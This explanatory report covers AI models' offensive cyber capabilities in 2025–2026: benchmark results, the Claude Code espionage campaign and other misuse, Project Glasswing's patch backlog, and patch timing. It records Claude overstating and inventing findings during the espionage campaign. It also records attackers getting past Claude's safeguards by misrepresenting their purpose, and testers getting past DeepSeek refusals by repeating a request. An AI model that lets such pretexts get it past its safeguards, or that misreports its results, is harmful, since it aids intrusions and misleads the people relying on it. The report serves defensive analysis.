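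AISI's shorter tests, by contrast, are too easy. The institute estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, but AISI can't say by how much because it has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

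### Later models and OpenAI's Critical threshold

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. On the security company Irregular's test of multi-step attacks, it completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to figures Epoch AI collected.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought a larger change. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds, the higher of which is Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities. By the launch in September, it had decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find zero-days in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit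 them without human direction.

This is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, but outside testing also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Astra still failed 62% of the challenges, so the Critical label doesn't mean it can break into every system.

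Some high scores may also come partly from memory, because a model can learn about old flaws from its training data. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's launch figures, reports that the model's score on one security benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The new version may also be harder, and the commentary is a secondhand source. But Carlini and colleagues were also concerned about memorisation, so they tested Mythos Preview on zero-days, where it could not have memorised the answer.

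### Who can use the capability

The danger from a model that can write such exploits also depends on who besides its developer gets access, which safeguards they meet and how much each attack costs them. The model harms nobody while only its developer uses it, so its existence does not mean that everyone faces an attacker who can write such exploits.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers under Project Glasswing, so that they could start fixing flaws before similar models became widely available. This restriction depends on the security of every permitted user's account, and there have been reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. The restriction also didn't stop competitors. GPT-5.5, a public model, appeared the same month and matched the first Mythos result on The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK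 cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains aren't limited to one family of models. But GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview on the hardest exploits, as the V8 results show.

The public version of GPT-5.5 also had safety filters. The model's 120 successes in ExploitGym came from a version with the filters off, which OpenAI provides to approved security researchers. When Wang and colleagues turned the default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. But the researchers used their ordinary instructions and didn't disguise the request the way an attacker would. Anthropic likewise found that its own public models can build exploits with the safeguards off, though fewer than Mythos Preview. For those models, safeguards are the main thing preventing paying customers from using this ability. Attackers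 also don't always need the best model. The group behind a 2025 espionage campaign used Claude Code, which anyone could buy.

Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail after that. AISI met very little resistance from the open-weight models it tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusal by repeating the request.

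In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the ranges, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These results put it 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has so few of them.

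Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind leading American models. That figure covers general ability, while AISI puts the same model about five months behind on short cyber tasks. CAISI agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

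If the 4-to-7-month lag also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against this calculation because GLM-5.2 matched models from before the jump in April, and that result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. They didn't say whether those would be open-weight models or commercial ones with safeguards.

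Cost is a weaker barrier. A run of Mythos Preview in ExploitBench cost $204 on average. Three runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it used to run its own code. Lee and Brumley note that Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. Finding new flaws costs more, because most searches fail. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand searches of the operating system OpenBSD. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen lesser findings. A criminal gang could afford either sum. Open-weight models are cheaper still. At advertised prices, one full-length run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

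So attackers in general do get the capability, after a delay that seems to be months rather than years. The delay helps only if system owners use it to install fixes.

### A step or a steep slope

The V8 results look more gradual than the word "threshold" suggests. Several public models could already gain control inside the sandbox on at least a quarter of the flaws. That completes most of the stages of a working exploit, though the remaining stages are the hardest. However, an attacker gets little from a nearly finished exploit, and the number of finished exploits goes from almost none to 18.

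The Last Ones shows the same pattern. The average number of completed steps rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, while the number of complete attacks in ten runs rose from zero to three. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and independent. A model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish about 3 runs in 10. Raising that success rate by about two percentage points, to 98.4%, would double the number of complete attacks to about 6 in 10.

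Mythos Preview was also an unusually large improvement for a single release. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests into one index and found the model roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, other models would have reached the same level by about November 2026. Models therefore seem to improve quickly but continuously, and "threshold" describes the narrow range of capability over which complete attacks go from never working to often working. Tests that record only complete attacks give little warning before models reach that range. On The Last Ones, for example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished no attacks, but a fairly small improvement could take its successor much further.

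## The espionage campaign run with Claude Code in 2025

In September 2025, seven months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic found hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations. Claude Code is a publicly available programming tool that lets the Claude model run commands and operate other software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. Over ten days, it banned the group's accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

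Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained the attribution in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly kept office hours and took weekends off. Klein said he couldn't disclose all the evidence, so outsiders can't fully check the attribution.

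### How people and the model divided the work

An operator entered a target, and software the group had built split the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. The operators got around the model's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested exploits. After a break-in, it collected passwords and other credentials, tried them on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept records that let operators resume an attack days later.

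People approved the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the internal network, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. Extracting a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes.

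Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, based partly on the volume and speed of its requests. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. This roughly agrees with Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. But the percentage leaves out building the software that coordinated the attacks, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part.

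Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to spend time checking every result, and Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the critics doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can search for on their own networks. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint about the missing indicators. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it.

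Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene. Standard tools might have done some of the tasks just as well. Anthropic's 80–90% figure is only an aggregate answer to the question about intervention, and nobody outside the company can reproduce it.

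Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, but disagrees about what follows from that. Beaumont is right that familiar defences should work against familiar techniques. But if ordinary tools are enough to get into some large organisations, attackers mainly need people to operate the tools, and a model that replaces those people makes a real difference.

The number of successes is also hard to interpret. CyberScoop reported that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic gives that as the number of targets. If "a handful" of breaches means five, the group breached about one target in six. Nobody knows how many targets a human team would have breached, so the campaign doesn't show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate.

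The group attacked servers, databases and internal services that were already part of the existing attack surface, so targets were at risk whether or not they used AI. Of the four factors, the campaign is the clearest evidence for a rise in attempts, because each attack took less human work. It gives much less reason to think that the loss per victim rose, because Anthropic gives no estimate of the damage and a stolen database is presumably worth the same whether a person or a model copied it.

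### Criminals, students and a lone hacktivist

By 2026 many other attackers were working similarly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Examples of what they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian state-linked espionage group | More than 20 | Mail records from at least eight organisations |
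| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Student data, a retailer's production systems, citizen records |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 organisations |

The hacktivist worked alone and got into a third of the European political parties, media outlets and think tanks they attacked. That is a high success rate, but Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so typical attackers probably do worse.

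AI agents can also help attackers reach more victims. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Breaching the provider gave the attackers access to many customers' data, but a small group working by hand might not have had time to go through it all.

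The Russian group's methods could affect the success rate. Its agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. If attackers can replace code faster than defenders learn to recognise it, detection will limit losses less than it has in the past. Anthropic says this is possible "at least in theory", and defenders can still look for suspicious behaviour instead of known code.

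Some attackers also looked for new flaws. One of the Chinese-speaking group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) still described attackers as using AI to speed up old methods, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic likewise says none of its 2026 cases depended on an entirely novel technique, which can be true even when the flaw is new. None of these intrusions used Mythos-class models, so they don't show what attackers could do with the strongest models.

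### Confirmed use and inference

The best evidence of AI use comes from a developer's own records. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and identified 13,873 actions in their activity. The data cover only accounts that one company caught, and many of their users may never have broken into anything.

Analysts can sometimes confirm from the malware alone that an attacker used AI, even without knowing who the attacker is. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and turns the reply into taps and swipes. Its code contains the instructions to the model.

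In the same May 2026 publication, Google's researchers report a criminal zero-day exploit that they believe, with high confidence, an AI model helped to find and write. They base this on the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. They don't think the criminals used Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of its kind, but the AI model's involvement is a strong inference. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login, so the attacker still needed a valid password. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale. SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' own errors probably got in the way, and Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit.

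Broader claims have weaker support. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers are probably using AI in some capacity. He may be right, but he was making an assumption rather than reporting a count.

Evidence of full autonomy is recent. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who, in the second quarter of 2026, used a chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and carry out the theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours. But Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets.

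In November Google reported a framework called exploit_agent that finds and exploits flaws without a person directing each step. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), this was the first time Google had identified attackers fully automating both tasks. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* links the framework to activity against French websites, particularly in media, entertainment and education. Hultquist said attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at a much larger scale.

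Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell AI models, and Google also sells defences against these attacks, so they have an interest in how powerful AI appears. They can also miss attacks that don't use their services. ITPro describes a China-linked group that hosted its own model on hijacked cloud computers during a campaign against US medical facilities. No AI developer would have a record of what that group asked its model to do, so the number of confirmed cases is a minimum.

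### What still limits attackers

Speeding up break-ins doesn't speed up the rest of a criminal business's work by the same amount. A hypothetical gang has 2,000 working hours a year. Each break-in attempt takes 40 hours, one in ten succeeds, and each success takes another 100 hours of negotiating with the victim and collecting the money. Including that later work, an attempt takes 50 hours on average, so the gang can make 40 a year. If AI cuts the 40 hours to 4, the average falls to 14 hours and the gang can make about 143 attempts a year, only 3.6 times as many.

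The gang also needs access to a model. Google calls the cost of the best models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, but many avoid this cost by stealing the keys that companies use to pay for AI services. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The keys' owners are charged for the usage, and the activity appears to be theirs.

Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets. A spy needs to know which organisation has the information a government wants, and a criminal needs a victim with something valuable to lose. Mass scanning avoids part of this problem, because the attacker can start with whatever systems are open. The Chinese-speaking group scanned organisations around the world but concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, so the number of systems scanned is much larger than the number attackers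 pursue.

Turning access into money is probably the tighter limit for criminals. One Russian-speaking group stole about 26 gigabytes of data from a company and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid. A model that writes the demand still can't make the victim willing to pay, and the price may fall if many gangs sell similar stolen records. Anthropic concludes that AI lowers attackers' costs while leaving the potential payoffs "largely unchanged". As attackers turn to smaller victims, the average loss per victim could fall while total losses rise.

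More attacks also mean more chances of getting caught. If each attack carries a 1% chance of a mistake that identifies the attacker, the chance of at least one such mistake is 33% over 40 attacks and 76% over 143. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server's address and several access tokens. Anthropic traced the Chinese-speaking group to the city of Changsha and identified two of its members as students. However, identified attackers are arrested only if the police where they live are willing to act.

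State hackers have less to fear from the police than criminals do, and they don't need a ransom. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she was surprised that GTG-1002, a Chinese state group, would use an American company's model, where detection was likely, when it could have built something in-house. She suggested that the group wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. That is speculation, but if she is right, the risk of exposure did not deter the group.

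## Project Glasswing: the time between finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The project began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, including operators in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read their code, and many of the maintainers are volunteers. These scans have the best public record, and finding flaws in the open-source projects has become much faster than fixing them.

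### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic published counts for each stage of the work as they stood on 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Valid flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed high or critical flaws among those checked | 1,094 |
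| High or critical reports sent to maintainers (a separate count) | 530 |
| Patched flaws among those reports | 75 |

The drop from 23,019 to 6,202 reflects only severity, since the model rated the other 16,817 candidates medium or low. The further drop to 1,752 reflects a review backlog, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Six outside security firms did most of this work, and by late May they had reached 28% of the serious candidates.

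Of the 1,752 candidates checked, 165 were false and 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated. The model was therefore much better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity. Anthropic projected that the 6,202 candidates would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws, which assumes that the unchecked candidates would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones.

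The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking, because some maintainers had asked to receive reports directly. The 530 are therefore not a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Anthropic had not yet reported a further 827 confirmed flaws.

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the 530 flaws. Anthropic gave three reasons: most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. With 455 of the 530 still open, that average can cover only flaws already fixed, which were probably quicker to patch.

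Companies that own their code fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. These companies can assign paid staff to the work and don't need to persuade an outside maintainer that a report is worth reading.

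### The backlog in November

The 75 patches covered only serious flaws, but the later totals cover flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes 97 patches for the same day in May, which is the right starting point for comparison. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the September and November figures.

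| Date in 2026 | Total findings | Marked fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Maintainers fixed about one flaw a day between May and September, and about one every four days after that. Anthropic updates its public list in occasional batches, so the dates are approximate, but the backlog clearly grew. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that maintainers had been told about another 4,866 flaws that they had not yet fixed.

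VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, calls the result a "staggering failure". The 217 fixes amount to less than 0.6% of the 37,966 findings, but most of those findings are unchecked candidates. The 217 also looks like an undercount, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work. The list also leaves out flaws the partners found in their own software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 such flaws, all verified, between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. Outsiders can't check that number, and verified flaws still need fixes.

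VulnCheck's criticism of the open-source work is stronger. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings straight to maintainers who sign up. This removes Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to the maintainers. The unreviewed findings also carry no 90-day deadline, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), so maintainers are under less pressure to deal with them.

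The quality of these reports varies a great deal. Penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner and found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess. The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, which may explain part of the difference. Curl has also been heavily audited, which may explain more of it. If a scanner raises the same number of false alarms in every project, they will make up a larger share of the reports for projects with few real flaws left.

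### How many systems are still open

A patch protects only the devices it is installed on. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that could let an attacker convincingly imitate a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but each product that contains the library still needs an update, and someone has to install that update on each device.

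A simple model shows how the patch window affects exposure. Suppose that half of the systems still open get the patch in every period of *h* days. After *t* days, the share still open is:

share open = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The table gives the result for attacks that start 3, 7 or 63 days after the patch comes out. The 87-day row uses the Moody's median for flaws that attackers were known to exploit.

| Time for half of systems to patch | Open on day 3 | Open on day 7 | Open on day 63 |
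|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 50% | 20% | Almost none |
| 43 days | 95% | 89% | 36% |
| 87 days | 98% | 95% | 61% |

If owners patch half of their remaining unpatched systems every 43 days, attackers who start on day 7 instead of day 63 find about two and a half times as many unpatched systems. Starting on day 3 adds few more, because nearly all systems are still unpatched on day 7. The shift from day 7 to day 3 hurts owners who patch quickly more. If they patch half of their remaining systems every 3 days, it raises the share still unpatched when the attack starts from 20% to 50%.

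The 43 days come from Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days a year earlier, CyberScoop reported. Verizon looked at flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so patching was already slowing.

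The model does not fit both of Verizon's figures well. With a 43-day half-life, owners would have closed 26% of flaws after only 19 days, and many of the flaws in the study were presumably older than that. The median probably counts only flaws that organisations eventually fixed, while the 26% also reflects those they left open. In that case, the model underestimates how many flaws remain open in the later weeks. If one system in ten never gets a patch, about 10% of systems are still vulnerable on day 63 even if the rest have a 3-day half-life, and an attacker can keep using the flaw for years.

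### When the attacks start

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that exploitation began an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates an average of minus 7 days, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch. Every system with the flaw is open to attack before a patch exists, so the day-7 column above is only an illustration.

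The average can be negative even when most exploited flaws aren't zero-days. If attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is also minus 7 days. A few long-running espionage campaigns could therefore lower the figure considerably. The figure also isn't good evidence about AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

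Other researchers get very different answers because they measure different things. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between public disclosure and exploitation for serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026. Rapid7 was tracking only 43 newly exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's median time from the publication of a CVE to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of the year, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws, many of them in add-ons for WordPress websites, which presumably interest attackers less than a company's firewall does.

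The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation, has become a focus of the dispute over how far that time has fallen. A chart of this kind can exaggerate the fall if it groups flaws by year of disclosure. A chart made in November 2026 can include a flaw from 2018 that attackers took about eight years to exploit, but it can include a flaw from September 2026 only if they exploited it within about two months. The recent data therefore leave out the slow cases, and the average falls even if attackers are no faster.

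VulnCheck avoids this problem by grouping flaws according to when the evidence of exploitation appeared. Its median could still fall when the number of new CVEs rises sharply, because a larger share of the flaws available to attackers, and so of those they exploit, will be recent. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in comparable counts for 2024 and 2025. The share exploited on or before publication day fell from 29% to 23%. Attackers may well be getting faster with the flaws they care most about, but these counts don't show a general collapse in the time owners have to fix them.

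There are still good reasons to expect one. Attackers have begun to automate the study of patches. The exploit_agent framework that Google found compares a program's code before and after an update to locate the flaw, then writes an exploit for it, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026).

The US government already requires much faster patching in some cases. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) reports that in October, CISA gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with four flaws that attackers were exploiting. One flaw was in Palo Alto Networks firewalls, and the company did not expect to release one of the fixed versions until two days before the deadline. Until then, customers could reduce the risk by letting only trusted internal addresses reach the firewall's management page.

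A three-day deadline that starts after attacks have begun can't protect the earliest victims. When Citrix fixed two exploited zero-days in its NetScaler products in September, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the update, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). An intruder already inside may keep their access after the flaw is fixed. Fast patching also leaves less time for testing, and a faulty update can crash systems, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

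### More discoveries than attacks

The number of known flaws has grown much faster than the number that attackers exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, and that attackers exploited only 0.23% of the year's new flaws. Attackers exploited 141 flaws of any age in those months, or about 18 a month, roughly 70% more than the 10.5 a month in 2025. A subheading in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) rounds this increase up to "almost 100%".

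Zero-day exploitation rose less, from 8 cases a month to 11, although August alone had 22. Google's researchers warn that a single campaign or a maker's release schedule can move such small monthly numbers. They also think public data miss many of the flaws that AI finds, because cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a CVE number.

Cisco's threat research unit, Talos, found a similar gap. In *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, Rosendahl (2026) asks whether the industry faces a "Bugmageddon" and notes in his subtitle that discovery isn't exploitation. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports Talos's finding that published flaws were up 105% on a year earlier, while additions to CISA's KEV catalogue were up 37%. In July, The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported no rise in the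 catalogue. The different reporting periods may explain part of that change, but exploitation may also lag behind discovery.

Many of the new flaws give attackers little opportunity. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July, 401 of which its own staff had reported. An equivalent update a year earlier fixed 11. When a maker quietly finds and fixes a flaw, the CVE count rises, but users are safer if they install the update. Chrome usually updates itself, so fixes reach its users much more easily than they reach firewalls or hospital databases.

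So far, attackers don't appear to favour the flaws that AI finds. Garrity checked 1,061 of them against records of exploitation and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Attackers had used two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. Both counts will probably rise, because exploitation can come months or years after disclosure. Attackers have exploited some flaws quickly. Help Net Security reports that an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which one group of attackers exploited within four days of disclosure, followed by five more groups within a week.

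The risk to organisations can stay high even as the percentage of exploited flaws falls, because an attacker needs only one working exploit for a widely used product. A thousand minor flaws elsewhere don't make that exploit less dangerous, but they do create work for the people who install patches. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. By the time Talos counted, attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. Owners who can't pick out those four in advance, and so patch in list order, may reach them too late.

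Some suppliers are releasing updates faster in response. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates. This shortens the wait for a fix, but customers have to install updates more often.

### Whether the flaws will run out

If the number of flaws is limited, new reports should eventually slow and software should become safer. The security specialists Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each fix noticeably reduces what is left for attackers to find if flaws are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense, because an attacker can find another.

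If there are few flaws to find, people searching independently should often find the same ones. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that other people find and publicly disclose about 5.7% of a stock of zero-day flaws within a year. This low rate suggests that flaws are plentiful, or at least that searchers looked in different places. It probably underestimates rediscovery, because it leaves out flaws that people find and keep secret.

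AI could raise the rediscovery rate considerably, since many people now run similar models over the same open-source code. The number of duplicates in Glasswing rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 in early November, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But some duplicates may be repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so the count can't be used to measure the rediscovery rate.

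A higher rediscovery rate would help defenders because a fix would more often remove a flaw that an attacker was secretly holding. It would also make delaying a fix more dangerous. At 5.7% a year, others would find about 14 of every 1,000 known but unfixed flaws within 90 days. At 50% a year, they would find about 157. Some of them would be attackers, so a disclosure period that was fairly safe in 2017 may be too long now.

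Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through existing code (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*). Experience with Linux gives this some support. On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, said the maintainer of BPF had told him that fixes were arriving faster than new bug reports. BPF is the part of Linux that lets small programs run safely inside the system's core. Torvalds wrote that "we may be starting to see the tide starting to turn", but added that most other areas hadn't reached that point, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*.

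The wording that the flood had peaked comes from The Register's coverage, which Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) repeated, not from Torvalds himself. He gave no counts, and a backlog can shrink because maintainers are fixing flaws faster, even if just as many remain to be found. BPF also had a head start because developers had been using AI to review its new code for some time, as Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* points out, and bugs they catch in review never become reports.

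Mozilla searched Firefox for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, and two versions later Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many. A fall in reports may therefore mean only that current models have found what they can, not that a program is free of flaws. If attackers get a stronger model first, they could find many flaws in code that looked nearly free of them.

New code also keeps adding flaws. Suppose a program gains 100 flaws a year and its maintainers remove a fifth of the existing ones each year. The total settles at 500, where additions and removals balance. If AI helps the maintainers remove half each year, the total settles at 200. But if developers also use AI to write twice as much code with the same rate of mistakes, it settles at 400, and most of the improvement is lost. Checking code before release reduces the number of flaws added, and many Glasswing partners now use the model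 for that.

Defenders can also make flaws harder to reach without finding them. Anthropic argued for this in October after using Claude to examine 25 open-source projects, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, Claude found 4,500 lines of experimental code that strangers could reach before logging in, although the feature was off by default. The developers' next release made about 20% of the program's code unreachable before login. This also protects against undiscovered flaws in that code, but only on servers whose owners install the new version.

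## PHP2Shell: AI-found flaws in software that millions of servers already ran

In August 2026, researchers working with AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, can let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Website owners were at risk whether or not they had ever used AI, because PHP had been running on internet-facing servers for decades. Attackers tried to exploit the flaws millions of times within a day of the patch, but three weeks later researchers had confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

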